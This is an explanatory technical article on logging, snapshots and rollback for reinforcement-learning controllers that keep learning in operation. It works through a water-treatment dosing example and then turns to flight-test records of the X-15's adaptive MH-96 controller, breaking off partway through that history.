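# Logging, snapshots and rollback for reinforcement-learning controllers that keep learning in operation

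## Controllers that keep learning after they are installed

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error. The program acts, receives a numerical score for the result, and adjusts itself so that actions with good scores become more likely. Engineers have used reinforcement learning to run chiller plants, fly drones and dose chemicals at waterworks. In each case the program is a controller, which reads sensors and sets actuators such as valves, motors and pumps. The system it controls is called the plant.

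Unlike an ordinary controller, one that uses online learning updates itself from data it gathers in service, so the version running a month later may differ a good deal from the version that passed the acceptance tests. Operators can manage this with logs, snapshots and rollback. A log is a time-stamped record of what the controller read, did and changed. A snapshot, or checkpoint, is a stored copy of its learned state. Rollback means restoring an earlier snapshot when the controller has got worse.

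### The control loop and the update

At each step, the controller reads its inputs and selects an action. One step later, it receives the next inputs and a reward, which is a single number calculated with a formula that engineers write. The policy is the rule that maps inputs to actions. Parameters, usually the weights of a neural network, define this rule, and the controller learns by changing them.

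Liu (2022) ran such a loop on a pilot plant in Drayton Valley, Alberta, for a University of Alberta master's thesis, *Improving Water Treatment Using Reinforcement Learning*. The pilot plant is a small copy of the town's drinking-water works that draws the same water and sends its output down the drain. The controller set the dose of polyaluminium chloride, a coagulant that makes fine particles clump together so that a filter can catch them. Every three seconds it could raise, lower or hold the dose. Liu's first reward formula subtracted one point for each millilitre of coagulant per minute and 114.3 points for each unit by which the turbidity (cloudiness) of the filtered water exceeded 0.3.

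Q-learning, the textbook method that Liu sets out, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total future reward to expect after taking action a on inputs s. After each step it corrects that estimate:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the next set of inputs, and "max" selects the highest-rated action a′ available there. The discount γ makes later rewards count for less. The step size α sets how far a single experience moves the estimate. The term in brackets is the error, the difference between the action's value as estimated from the latest step and the old estimate.

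This example uses Liu's constants, α = 0.01 and γ = 0.99. The dose is 4 millilitres a minute and turbidity is a harmless 0.2, so the reward is −4. The current estimate for holding the dose is −400, the discounted total of a reward of −4 at every step forever. The best estimate for the next inputs is −390. The bracket is then −4 − 386.1 + 400 = 9.9, so the estimate rises by 0.01 × 9.9 = 0.099 to −399.901.

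Even a change this small can immediately alter what the controller does. If "lower the dose" had a value of −399.95 for the same inputs, it was the top-rated action before the update, and holding is the top-rated action after it. Liu warns that although the values move gradually, a policy that always takes the highest-valued action can switch from one second to the next.

A neural network has no separate entry for each situation. Each parameter moves by α times the error times its gradient, which measures how strongly that parameter affects Q(s, a). With the numbers above, a parameter whose gradient is 0.5 rises by 0.0495. The same parameters serve every other set of inputs too, so a lesson about clear water also shifts the doses for muddy water. (Liu's first controller actually ran a close relative of Q-learning, Expected Sarsa, which replaces the maximum with an average over the actions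 the policy might take.)

### A larger dosing controller as the running example

The running example from here on is a scaled-up version of the pilot, a water-treatment dosing controller with 50 sensor inputs, 5 actuator outputs (three chemical pumps, a mixer and a filter pump) and 100,000 parameters. It makes one decision a second, or 86,400 a day. If each actuator can only go up, go down or hold, every decision is a choice among 3⁵ = 243 combinations.

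The example is invented, but its size is realistic. In *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) ran chiller plants using 50 measurements and 12 action values. In *GVFs in the Real World*, Janjua, Shah and colleagues (2023) studied a water plant whose sensors produce 480 values a second, and the network that predicts those values has 722,945 weights.

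The pace of one decision a second is less realistic, and mainly keeps the arithmetic simple. Janjua and colleagues note that plants typically change the chemical dose no more than once a day. In WaterWorld's *RLCore launches reinforcement learning tool for water system optimization*, the co-founder of RLCore, which sells a learning controller for waterworks, speaks of a change every five minutes.

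### Frozen, retrained or always learning

Engineers can install a learned policy in three ways. The most common is to train it beforehand and switch learning off. *Position* (Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi, 2026), which argues that many deployed controllers should keep learning, calls this "train-then-fix". Its examples include AlphaGo and controllers for stratospheric balloons and for the plasma in fusion experiments. A frozen policy is the easiest to vouch for, because the tested version is the running version, but it can't adapt when the plant changes.

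Janjua and colleagues measured that weakness. They trained a network on water-plant data from November, then ran a frozen copy and a copy that kept learning over the first week of December. Both copies' predictions of water temperature and filter pressure were far off at first, and only the learning copy's became accurate. In a shorter test, with four days of data for training and the next day for the trial, the frozen network did well, so the benefit of continued learning depends on how far conditions have drifted. The experiment tested predictions on recorded data and does not show whether a learning controller would have dosed any better.

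A second way is to retrain at intervals. Luo and colleagues' cooling controller chose an action every five minutes, and the system retrained its network each day on all the data collected so far. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that when no available action is safe, the learned controller returns control of the chillers to the building's older rule-based program. That program is a fallback controller, a separate, simpler and trusted controller that takes over when the learned one looks unsafe.

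Or the parameters can change continuously, after every step or every few steps. RLCore's product works roughly like this, by WaterWorld's account, after a warm-up on a year or two of the plant's historical data. *Self-Optimizing Control of Continuous Processes Based on Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a common engineering reason for doing so. Its policy learns first on a mathematical model of a chemical process, and the model never quite matches the real thing, so the design calls for further updates from process data. (The case study itself is a simulated reactor.)

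Retraining and continuous learning overlap. Behdin and colleagues count retraining as continual learning when the system itself triggers it. For anyone supervising the plant, the label matters less than how many versions go live and whether a person looks at them first. A frozen dosing controller has one version for its whole service life. Daily retraining produces 365 versions a year, few enough to test one by one, while an update every second produces 86,400 a day, too many to test individually.

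### Where the learner sits

The program that computes the updates can run on a separate device from the one that moves the valves. MathWorks, the maker of MATLAB, compares three layouts in its guide *Examine Approaches to Fine Tune a Deployed Policy*. In the first, the policy and learner both run on a desktop computer that exchanges readings and commands with the plant, but the delays are hard to predict, so this suits only slow plants. In the second, both run on the controller board, though a typical board lacks the memory and computing power for learning. In the third, the policy runs on the board while a separate machine learns from the data it sends and periodically returns new parameters.

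Liu's pilot was slow enough to use the desktop layout. The agent ran on a client machine that connected over the internet to a server wired to the plant's control hardware.

*Anchored Learning for On-the-Fly Adaptation* (El Mabsout, Mysore and colleagues, 2023) describes a racing drone that ran its policy on board while the learner ran on the ground. The drone sent 244 observations a second to the ground by radio. A new network took about 11 seconds to arrive, while the drone kept flying with the old one, and about 134 milliseconds to switch in. The drone verified each network before using it. This check catches transmission errors, but a policy that arrives intact can still fly badly.

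The dosing controller's learner could run inside the controller or separately, since an ordinary computer updates 100,000 parameters in far less than a second. Separating the learner helps oversight because new parameters reach the plant at a definite moment, when an operator can copy, test or refuse them. When the learner runs inside the controller, the parameters change in place, and an operator has this opportunity only if someone builds in a pause.

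### How such a controller gets worse

Degradation here means a lasting fall in performance or safety margin. Updates to the controller or changes in the plant can cause it. Five causes come up repeatedly.

**A bad sensor corrupts the reward.** Engineers usually compute the reward from sensor readings, so the controller learns from the sensor's errors. Behdin and colleagues describe a degrading sensor as "poisoning any learning signal". If a dirty turbidity sensor in the worked step reads 0.5 when the true value is 0.2, the reward drops from −4 to −26.86, the error changes from +9.9 to −12.96, and the update lowers the estimate when it should have raised it. A steady upward offset like this can drive the dosing controller to overdose. A sensor stuck at one value drives it to underdose, because only the chemical cost then varies with the action and the cheapest dose, zero, looks best.

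A network that trains on recent data can lose its competence in situations the data no longer contain, which is called catastrophic forgetting. El Mabsout and colleagues let a tethered drone adapt mostly on gentle commands, and it then lost control when given a large one. Liu's pilot of the dosing controller ran in winter, when the incoming water was clean, and in all five runs the controller learned to stop dosing altogether, which was correct at the time. After months on such water, a controller may no longer dose properly when the spring thaw brings mud and organic matter.

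**The network stops being able to learn.** Researchers call this loss of plasticity. Juliani and Ash (2024), in *A Study of Plasticity Loss in On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found it pervasive when conditions shift. Several remedies from other settings failed, and some did worse than no remedy, but one family of "regenerative" methods helped consistently. *Loss of Plasticity in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) found that only a tiny fraction of the units in affected networks still produced any output. In the dosing controller, the updates would still run every second, but after a few years of changing seasons they would barely alter the doses.

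**Exploration goes wrong.** A learning controller has to try actions that it does not rate best, or it will never discover better ones. Liu's first controller picked a random action 5% of the time. At one decision a second, that is about 4,300 random actions a day, and an unlucky run of them could push the dose well away from where it should be. Too little exploration also does harm, because a controller that never tries a lower dose cannot learn that it would be enough. Luo and colleagues' controller explored more selectively. It first discarded actions that it predicted would break a constraint. It then normally lowered the scores of actions with uncertain predictions, but raised them when exploring.

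The plant, its surroundings or the goal can change after a controller is installed, which is called non-stationarity. Rivers change with the seasons, filters age, and sensors foul over weeks until somebody cleans them. Goals change too. Between two versions of the pilot experiment, Liu tightened the turbidity threshold from 0.3 to 0.1 to match what the operators did in practice. A dosing policy that scored perfectly under the old threshold could fail under the new one even if no update was faulty.

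### What each measure is for

The log is used to diagnose changes in performance. Cloudy water in April could come from any of the five causes, and the remedies differ. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Plasticity Injection* (2023) distinguishes two of them, noting that a failing system may have lost plasticity or may be unable to explore. Improvements need diagnosis too. When Liu lengthened the interval between decisions to three minutes, the reward improved, but Liu could not rule out luck or cleaner incoming water after less rain.

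The snapshot is for preservation. Each update overwrites the parameters before it, so without a copy last week's good controller no longer exists.

Rollback is a recovery measure that works best when the updates themselves caused the problem. If a dirty sensor led to the bad updates, somebody has to clean it before restoring the controller, or the same errors will be learned again. If the river has changed since the snapshot, the older parameters may suit it even less than the current ones.

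Logging, snapshots and rollback do not prevent the first harmful action, because they all come into play afterwards, and in water treatment the delay can be long. When Liu changed the dose on the pilot, the organic carbon reading of the filtered water took about 30 minutes to respond and about three hours to level off. With the same delay, the dosing controller would make 1,800 more decisions, and as many updates, before the first sign of trouble. Rollback would then restore the parameters but would not remove the excess coagulant from the filter. Preventing harm requires something that acts beforehand, such as hard limits on the dose. According to RL Core's *Drayton Valley Coagulant Dosing Agent*, the commercial system now running in Drayton Valley adjusts the dose only within bounds that the operators manage.

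## What to record, what to store and how to restore it

An operator at the dosing plant notices cloudy water after the controller has been cutting the coagulant dose for days. A log of inputs and actions shows the sensor readings the controller received and how far it cut the dose. But the same entries could come from a sound policy with a faulty sensor or from a policy spoiled by a week of bad updates. To tell these apart, an engineer also has to know how the parameters came to produce the low dose.

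### The log, field by field

The log should hold each input twice, as the sensors delivered it and as the policy received it. Software between the two scales the readings, fills gaps and clips extremes. The Q-learning method in *NASDAQ* (2026), for example, rescales its inputs with running statistics and clips the result to a fixed range. If two storms both push the rescaled turbidity past the end of that range, the policy receives the same value for both, even if one was much worse. Without both copies, an engineer can't tell whether the sensor was wrong or the software distorted a correct reading.

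Each action also needs two entries, one for what the policy proposed and one for what the plant carried out. If the coagulant pump is already at its upper limit and the controller keeps proposing to raise it, the pump stays where it is. Anyone reading only the proposals would attribute the clear water that follows to an increase that never happened, and a learner that trains on those proposals makes the same mistake. The proposals are still needed because engineers cannot tell from the executed actions alone whether the policy, a limit or an operator chose the dose.

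The action probability is the chance that the policy gave to the action it took. If the dosing controller takes a random action 5% of the time, as Liu's first one did, its top-rated combination has a probability of 0.95 + 0.05/243 = 0.9502, and each of the other 242 has 0.05/243 = 0.0002. The logged probability therefore shows whether a sudden cut in the dose was a random trial (0.0002) or the action the policy preferred (0.9502). Statistical estimates of how a different policy would have performed also depend on this number.

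The reward entry helps an engineer tell whether the scoring was wrong or the controller did badly under sound scoring. It needs to include the version number of the reward formula. A dose of 4 millilitres a minute with turbidity at 0.2 scored −4 under Liu's first threshold of 0.3. Under the later threshold of 0.1, with the same penalty weight, it would score −15.43. An engineer who didn't know the threshold had changed would mistake the lower score for a sudden collapse in performance.

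Each logged action also needs the version number of the parameters that produced it. A timestamp is a poor substitute when the learner runs on a separate machine. New parameters take time to arrive, as with El Mabsout and colleagues' drone, so an action taken just after an update may still come from the previous version.

Finally, the log needs to record every update and the data it used, or nobody can tell which experiences moved the parameters towards the low dose. The time of an update does little to identify its data, because many learners train on random samples from a replay buffer, a store of past transitions (an input, the action taken, the reward and the next input). If the buffer holds a million transitions, the update at 14:05 may have used data from any of the last 11 days.

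Abdullah X (2025), in *Unlearning at Scale*, built such an update log for training language models. The fixed part of each record takes 32 bytes and includes the random seed, the step size, the update number and a checksum. A separate list names the training examples in order, and in the largest run it took up about five times as much space as the fixed records.

In ordinary machine learning, training and deployment are separate stages with separate records. The safety-assurance process in *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) lists a development log from training and an erroneous-behaviour log from deployment. A controller that learns in operation needs both logs at once, timestamped from a common clock.

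### What belongs in a snapshot

The parameters are enough to run an old policy if its inputs and outputs are still scaled the same way. To resume learning from that policy, or to re-run the log, an engineer also needs everything else the program reads.

| Item | Size in the dosing controller | Effect of leaving it out |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 400 kB | No policy to restore |
| Optimiser state | 800 kB | The first updates after a restore go astray |
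| Normalisation statistics | Under 1 kB | Inputs and actions change their meaning |
| Replay buffer | 424 MB, or a few bytes as pointers | The learner trains on different data |
| Recurrent memory, if the network has one | About 1 kB | The policy lacks its running summary of recent inputs |
| Random-number state | About 2.5 kB | A re-run draws different samples and exploratory actions |
| Code version and settings | Under 1 kB | The same parameters may produce different actions |

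The optimiser is the part of the program that turns gradients into parameter changes. Adam, a common one, keeps two running averages for each parameter, one of recent gradients and one of their squares. These averages are called moments. Adam moves the parameter by roughly the step size times the first average divided by the square root of the second.

Suppose a faulty reward has pushed one parameter the same way for a long time, and an engineer restores the old parameters but not Adam's old moments. Even if the new gradients are zero, the first moment shrinks by only a tenth at each update in Adam's usual setting. The parameter therefore moves another 0.9 of a full step in the bad direction, then 0.81, and so on, for a total of about nine full steps. Resetting the moments to zero causes a different problem, because Adam's next update then moves every parameter with a nonzero gradient by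 nearly a full step, however small that gradient is. *Automatic Stability and Recovery for Neural Network Training* (Or, 2026) defines rollback as restoring parameters and optimiser state together.

Normalisation statistics take up almost no space and are easy to forget. Networks usually work with actions rescaled to run from about −1 to 1. Hong, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FAN*, use the formula

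scaled action = 2 × (action − low) / (high − low) − 1

where low and high are the 1st and 99th percentiles of the actions in some reference data. To move the actuator, the program runs the formula backwards. With a range of 0 to 8 millilitres a minute, an output of 0.5 means a dose of 6. If the program recalculates the range after a quiet winter and gets 0 to 4, the same 0.5 means a dose of 3. No parameter has changed, yet the controller doses half as much. Every scaled action already in the replay buffer has changed its meaning too.

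Hong and colleagues measured the effect on two-armed robots that learned five tasks in a row. They scored the final policy out of 100 and averaged over four such series. With statistics set once from a broad calibration set and then frozen, the robots scored 95.3. Recalculating the statistics at each new task brought the score down to 59.0, and using different statistics in training and operation brought it down to 25.9. Freezing the range of the first task gave 77.0, because that range did not always cover later movements. (The robots learned from demonstrations rather than rewards, but the scaling works the same way in both.)

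*NFQ2.0* (2025), by contrast, reports that recalculating the input statistics after every episode made no significant difference to a controller that balances a pole on a cart. The network kept training between episodes and seems to have adapted to the new scaling. A rollback that restores only the parameters leaves no time to adapt, because the old parameters are immediately used with the new statistics. This is closest to the mismatch that scored 25.9, so the statistics have to be saved and restored with the parameters.

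Some programs keep other state that is easy to overlook. The method in *NASDAQ* excludes episodes with abnormally low returns from its statistics. It identifies them using a list of recent returns, so that list belongs in the snapshot too. Restarting from a snapshot also requires deciding what to do with settings changed during operation. *AutoRL* (Tang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes AI agents that supervise the reinforcement learning of language models and sometimes restart it from a snapshot. Before each planned restart, the supervising agent decides which live changes to build into the new run, which to reapply later and which to drop.

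### How much space this takes

A minimal log entry for the dosing controller has 50 inputs, 5 actions and a reward. At 4 bytes per number, that is 224 bytes, and 86,400 entries a day take up about 19 MB. Adding the preprocessed inputs, the executed actions, the probability, a time stamp and a version number raises this to about 40 MB. If each update samples 32 transitions, a 32-byte update record and the list of samples add another 14 MB. The full log takes up about 54 MB a day, or 20 GB a year, which fits on a memory card.

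The 100,000 parameters take 400 kB and the two optimiser moments take another 800 kB, so each snapshot is 1.2 MB. Hourly snapshots add 28.8 MB a day.

The replay buffer would take up most of the storage if every snapshot held its own copy. Each transition has 50 inputs, 5 actions, a reward and 50 next inputs, or 424 bytes, so a million of them take 424 MB. Hourly copies would add over 10 GB a day. But a buffer that keeps the latest million transitions is the same as the last 11.6 days of log, so a snapshot can store pointers to the first and last entries instead. Checkpoints in *Zephon* (2026), a data-loading system for training large models, similarly hold pointers to pieces of data and a marker for the current position.

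Pointers only work while the log entries they point to exist. To keep 30 days of snapshots usable, the operator has to keep nearly 42 days of log.

### Reconstructing an earlier version

Saving all 86,400 versions of the controller would take about 104 GB a day. Storing only the change made by each update, as *TierCheck* (2026) does between the full snapshots of a language model in training, would still take about 35 GB without compression. Using the log would take less storage, because it holds what the learner needs to compute the changes again.

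Suppose the engineer wants the exact controller that acted at 14:05:12.

1. Look up the parameter version in the log entry for that second.
2. Load the 14:00 snapshot, including the optimiser, normalisation and random-number state.
3. Take the next 312 update records in order. For each one, fetch the transitions it names, set the recorded step size and seed, and apply the update rule.
4. Give the resulting policy the logged input, and compare its action and probability with the logged ones.

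Each update computes Sₜ₊₁ = U(Sₜ, Dₜ), where S is the full snapshot state, D is the data and settings for that update, and U is the update program. If U always returns the same output for the same input, the first state and the ordered list of D values determine every later state.

This works in practice for much larger networks. Abdullah X re-ran the training of a language model with 2.8 billion parameters and recovered every parameter and the optimiser state bit for bit. *ReplayAudit* (2026) reports the same for all 2,100 training steps it tested, on models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. Both systems recorded the necessary controls from the start and forced the hardware to calculate repeatably. Abdullah X's result covers only single graphics processors.

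Without such precautions U is not repeatable, because computers round after every addition, so the order of additions affects the result. In standard double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Parallel hardware splits a long sum among many units and may combine the parts in a different order. According to *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024), two models trained on different types of graphics processor can end up with different weights despite the same data order and random seed. *Hawkeye* (2026) says that even the same hardware can give different results when it schedules the work differently, and that the differences can accumulate over a run.

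Rounding errors do limited damage in a re-run of the dosing controller, because the readings and actions come from the log and cannot change. The errors can still shift the parameters slightly and change which of two nearly tied doses the controller prefers. Running the network on one ordinary processor core avoids most of the problem, and the network is small enough to run comfortably that way.

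Data order also affects whether a run can be reproduced. *OPEN-1B* (2026), which documents a language-model training run designed for auditing, notes that repeatable arithmetic is not enough, since ordinary data loaders can deliver examples in a different order on a different arrangement of machines. The run solves this with a single fixed sequence that every machine follows. A learning controller has no sequence fixed in advance, so it has to log the order in which the learner used the data.

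Reconstruction also depends on the software and hardware used to re-run the log. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) lists what an exact re-run of a language model's output requires, including driver versions, hardware model and number format, but calls the list "necessary controls" rather than a guarantee. An operator can test reconstruction by starting from the 14:00 snapshot, re-running an hour of log and comparing the result with the 15:00 snapshot. If they differ, the size of the difference shows how far to trust reconstructions of states between snapshots.

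An approximate match is often enough to explain a change in dosing. *TierCheck* accepts small rounding differences in exchange for faster recovery. Exactness matters more when people disagree about whether someone tampered with the controller. *ReplayAudit*, meant for checking outsourced training, ties each snapshot cryptographically to the records. When its developers removed that tie, a forged checkpoint could pass the audit.

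### Tracing a bad action to its training data

Once the engineer has the controller that cut the dose, they need to find the records that trained it to do so. Researchers call this data attribution. *A Snapshot of Influence* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) develops a version for online reinforcement learning with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which repeatedly collects a batch of experience with a fixed policy, then updates the policy on that batch.

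The method scores each training record's influence by comparing the direction in parameter space that would make the bad action more likely with the direction in which the record moved the parameters. The score is the sum of the products of their matching components. With two parameters, suppose the bad action becomes more likely along (0.5, −0.2). A record that moved the parameters along (0.4, 0.1) scores 0.20 − 0.02 = 0.18, so it made the action more likely. A record that moved them along (−0.3, 0.2) scores −0.15 − 0.04 = −0.19, so it made the action less likely.

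Hu and colleagues also scored records by their effect on total reward, in simulated games, driving and walking tasks. The most harmful records had badly wrong advantage estimates, meaning the learner had misjudged how much better or worse an action was than its usual choice. Removing the harmful records and repeating the update from the same starting parameters improved performance. When this was done in every round, the learner matched the performance of standard training in 20 to 67% fewer rounds. Discarding records at random did worse than discarding none.

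The method covers only the latest batch, so it can't identify the records that spoiled the dosing policy if the policy learned from them six days ago. Nautiyal (2026), in *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, tested attribution over a longer period by planting a known cause. A small language model received extra reward for producing a nonsense word during only the first 200 of 1,000 training steps. Existing attribution methods picked out the responsible records four to five times better than chance, but ranking records by gradient size, which ignores the nonsense word, did about as well. Among the steps that had trained the model at all, every method was close to chance. The methods could identify which steps trained the model but not which records within those steps were responsible for the behaviour, partly because all the records in a step shared one stored gradient.

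Nautiyal then tried computing a gradient for each record separately, and the results changed from one run to the next. The training logs held hashes instead of the original text. A hash is a short digital fingerprint that can confirm a record is authentic but can't be used to recover it, so Nautiyal had to run this test on newly generated responses.

Retraining without some of the records gave a clearer result. In an earlier, closely matched experiment, removing the specially rewarded records reduced the planted behaviour by 15 to 35 percentage points, while removing the same number of other records had no effect. A plant operator can run a similar test by replaying the log from a snapshot without the suspect entries.

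That re-run also has a limit, which *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (Rege, 2026) works out mathematically. A record changes the controller's parameters, which changes its later actions and therefore the records that follow. The re-run misses this effect because it holds all the later records fixed.

One of Rege's examples is a learner with two options, here a low and a high dose. After each reward, it raises the log-odds of the chosen option by the step size times the reward, divided by the probability of that choice. Suppose it starts at 50:50, uses a step size of 0.5 and earns a reward of 1 for either dose. If it chooses the low dose twice, its probability of choosing low rises from 0.50 to 0.73 and then to 0.84. Re-running the log without the first update gives a final probability of 0.73, so that update appears to be worth 0.11. But without the first update, the learner would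 have chosen its second dose at 50:50 and might have picked high. Averaged over both possible second choices, the final probability of choosing low is 0.50 without the first update and 0.70 with it, so by this measure the update was worth 0.20.

Rege also gives a case where the two answers have opposite signs, and proves that re-running logs cannot in general recover the second answer. It can be recovered in a simplified setting where the learner affects later data only through actions with known probabilities, and the original learner had some chance of taking every action the altered one would take. This is another reason to log the action probability. Without it, an engineer can establish that certain records moved the parameters, but not what the plant would have been like if the recorded events had never occurred.

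### The rollback procedure

At the dosing plant, the raw log shows that the turbidity sensor has read exactly 0.2 since 09:20 the previous Tuesday. The sensor is stuck, which explains why the controller learned to underdose.

The operator can start responding without knowing any of this. When they see cloudy water, they switch to the fallback controller and save a snapshot of the faulty one, because restoring older parameters in place would overwrite the evidence.

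The engineer needs to restore the latest snapshot from before the sensor stuck, which was taken at 09:00 on the previous Tuesday. The latest one from before the water turned cloudy, taken at 14:00 that day, includes a week of learning from the sensor's faulty readings. Abdullah X uses the same rule to remove training examples, by finding the earliest update that any of them affected and taking the latest snapshot from before it. The operator must therefore keep snapshots for longer than degradation can go unnoticed. Thirty days of hourly snapshots take less than 1 GB.

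The log does not show when some causes began. For example, a controller that slowly forgets how to treat muddy water shows no sign of it while the water is clear. To find when the decline began, the engineer can test old snapshots on recorded muddy-water inputs, starting in the middle of the 30 days and halving the interval each time. Ten tests are enough to search 720 snapshots if performance fell once and stayed down.

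The chosen snapshot needs two tests before it controls anything. The first checks that it was restored correctly. Given an input logged just after 09:00 that Tuesday, the restored policy should reproduce the logged action and probability. A mismatch suggests that something is missing, perhaps the normalisation statistics. The second checks whether the policy suits present conditions, by giving it recent inputs and comparing the doses it proposes with the fallback's doses and the plant's limits. This can expose an absurd dose, but it can't show how the plant would have responded to a dose it never received.

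The engineer should restore most of the snapshot as a unit, with two exceptions. Recurrent memory from last Tuesday summarises river conditions that are now out of date, so the engineer should rebuild it by feeding the policy the last few hours of inputs. If the plant has adopted a stricter turbidity threshold since then, the engineer should keep the new threshold.

The replay buffer is still a danger after the sensor works again. Between 09:20 on the first Tuesday and 14:05 on the second, the controller gathered 621,900 transitions, so 62% of the current buffer comes from the stuck sensor. Restoring the old parameters but keeping this buffer will teach the controller the same mistake again, which restoring the old pointers prevents.

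If the sensor had read 0.3 too high, the engineer could have corrected the raw readings, recalculated the rewards and used the week's data. When a sensor sticks, the true values are lost unless a second instrument recorded them.

When only some records are bad, the engineer can also go back to the snapshot and re-run the log without them, which keeps what the controller learned from the rest. Abdullah X found that giving unwanted examples zero weight in their original places produced different parameters from deleting them and closing the gaps. The engineer has to re-run everything from the earliest bad record onward. If the fault is confined to yesterday, that is one day. If a single bad record is equally likely to be anywhere in the history, the re-run covers half the history on average, and with 20 scattered records it covers 95%. For a large language model this can take nearly as much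 computation as the original training. For the dosing controller a week is only about 600,000 small updates, which take ten minutes at a thousandth of a second each.

Resuming training with the same settings can cause the same failure again. During a 14.7-day training run, Tang and colleagues' supervising agents handled 11 failures, seven of them numerical breakdowns. Besides returning to saved checkpoints, they cut the step size by more than half and tightened the limits on updates. A cautious operator can also run the restored policy with learning off for a while. The operator can then check whether the old policy still works separately from whether it is safe to train.

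### Keeping track of branches

A restored controller usually takes its step counter from the snapshot. Suppose the 09:00 snapshot was taken at step 10,000,000 and the faulty controller ran past step 10,620,000. After the rollback, the counter restarts from 10,000,000, and step 10,300,000 occurs a second time, with different parameters, inputs and actions. A log search for that step will return two entries. A program that reconstructs a controller from step numbers alone could mix updates from both histories and produce a controller that never existed.

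Tang and colleagues saw step numbers repeat after rollbacks in their work with language models. In one comparison, a general-purpose AI agent supervised 273 training steps and returned to earlier checkpoints four times. As a result, 122 steps reused earlier step numbers, leaving 151 distinct numbers.

AutoRL solves this by recording each resumed run's parent run and the checkpoint it started from. If a run resumes from checkpoint 100, its history consists of the parent's steps up to 100, followed by its own steps. The parent's later steps stay in the archive as an abandoned branch. The dosing plant can do the same by giving every log entry a branch number as well as a step number, and by recording who started each branch, from which snapshot and why. The plant should keep the abandoned branch because it contains the only evidence of how the controller went wrong.

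### What rollback does not restore

Rolling back the controller's software does not return the plant to its earlier state. Luo, Bai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* that robot grippers wear, calibration drifts, and restoring the software does not repair an object that the robot has damaged. At the waterworks, a week of underdosing may have left fine particles deep in the filter, and the old policy has never controlled a filter in that condition. The operator may have to wash the filter before handing control to the old policy.

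Replacing hardware after a snapshot was taken causes a subtler mismatch. If technicians fitted a new coagulant pump on Friday and it delivers 10% more at the same setting, a policy restored from the previous Tuesday's snapshot will overdose by 10% until it adapts. The normalisation statistics in the snapshot also describe the old equipment. The engineer can spot such changes by checking the maintenance entries in the log before choosing a snapshot.

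Operators also adapt to the controller. During the bad week, the night shift may have started routinely adding coagulant by hand. If they keep doing this once the controller doses correctly again, the water is overdosed, and the controller may learn from the result. Operators need to know which version is running and which of their workarounds to drop. The record of executed actions also shows where people had been stepping in.

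The river has also changed since the snapshot was taken. A snapshot from before the spring thaw may lack everything the controller learned about muddy water, including the lessons that were sound. The further back the engineer goes to get to a point before the problem began, the more sound learning the controller loses. If no snapshot is both clean and recent enough, the fallback controller may have to stay in charge while the learner trains on the clean part of the log.

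## Accident and flight-test records of self-adjusting aircraft controllers

In the late 1950s, aircraft were already flying with adaptive controllers, which change their own settings. These controllers are related to reinforcement-learning controllers but older, and they use no reward or exploration. An adaptive controller measures an error, the difference between a signal in the aircraft and the value that signal should have, and changes its settings to reduce it. Adaptive controllers are useful evidence because they flew for years with recorders running and one of them played a part in a fatal accident.

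On 15 November 1967 the third X-15, a rocket-powered research aircraft, broke up over the California desert, killing its pilot, Major Michael Adams. It carried an adaptive controller, the Honeywell MH-96. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) describes this as the only aerospace flight accident to kill the crew of a vehicle with adaptive flight control.

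### What the MH-96 changed in flight

An X-15 dropped from under the wing of a B-52 bomber at about 45,000 feet, climbed under rocket power and glided to a landing about 12 minutes later. On the highest flights, it coasted out of the atmosphere before descending. The pressure of the passing air on the tail ranged from 1,889 pounds per square foot to almost nothing, and as it fell, the surfaces that steered the aircraft went from powerful to useless.

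A controller compensates for this by adjusting its gain, the number of degrees it moves a surface for each degree per second of error in the aircraft's rate of rotation. With a gain of 0.4, the controller moves the tail 2 degrees for an error of 5 degrees per second. In air where the tail is half as effective, the same response takes 4 degrees of movement, so the gain must be 0.8.

On the other two X-15s the pilot selected the gains. The MH-96 set its own, one each for pitch, roll and yaw. According to NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971), it raised each gain until the control loop was on the verge of oscillating and tried to hold it there, at what engineers call the critical gain. A filter picked out signals near the frequency at which the loop would start to oscillate, and a circuit compared their strength with a fixed reference. Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky,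 in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, write the comparison as

y = |G(s) δ| − k

where δ is the controller's output, G(s) is the filter and k is the reference. If the filtered signal has a strength of 0.3 and the reference is 0.2, y is +0.1 and the gain goes down. If the strength is only 0.1, y is −0.1 and the gain goes up.

A snapshot of the MH-96 would have held little more than three gains, compared with the dosing controller's 100,000 parameters. During re-entry, it would also have been out of date within seconds, because the right gain depends on the outside air. Rollback is therefore of little use for this kind of controller. The MH-96 had something closer to a fallback controller, with fixed-gain channels that always ran alongside the adaptive ones and kept the total gain from falling below a usable minimum. The pilot could also lower the gain by hand or disengage the system.

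### The record before the accident

The MH-96 flew 65 times and appeared successful for most of that time. NASA counted two lasting failures that affected its performance, and the pilot noticed only one of them. Eight other electronic components failed without any effect in flight, and maintenance technicians found them afterwards. These failures had no effect partly because the circuitry was duplicated and partly because the controller adapted. When one of two paired channels failed, the gain changer in the other adjusted to compensate. This helps the flight in progress, but it hides the fault from an operator who watches only performance.

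Pilots rated the adaptive aircraft about the same as the fixed-gain ones through most of a flight. They preferred it where the air was thin, especially during re-entry, when its higher gain damped swings before the air pressure built up.

However, Thompson and Welsh report in *Flight Test Experience with Adaptive Control Systems* that operation away from the critical gain was "the rule rather than the exception", and they explain how the gain could become too high or too low.

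The gain could go too low because turbulence, structural vibration, electrical noise and the pilot's stick movements all contain some energy at the frequencies the filter passes. The circuit treated this energy as oscillation and reduced the gain. This usually did little harm, because the aircraft still handled acceptably at minimum gain.

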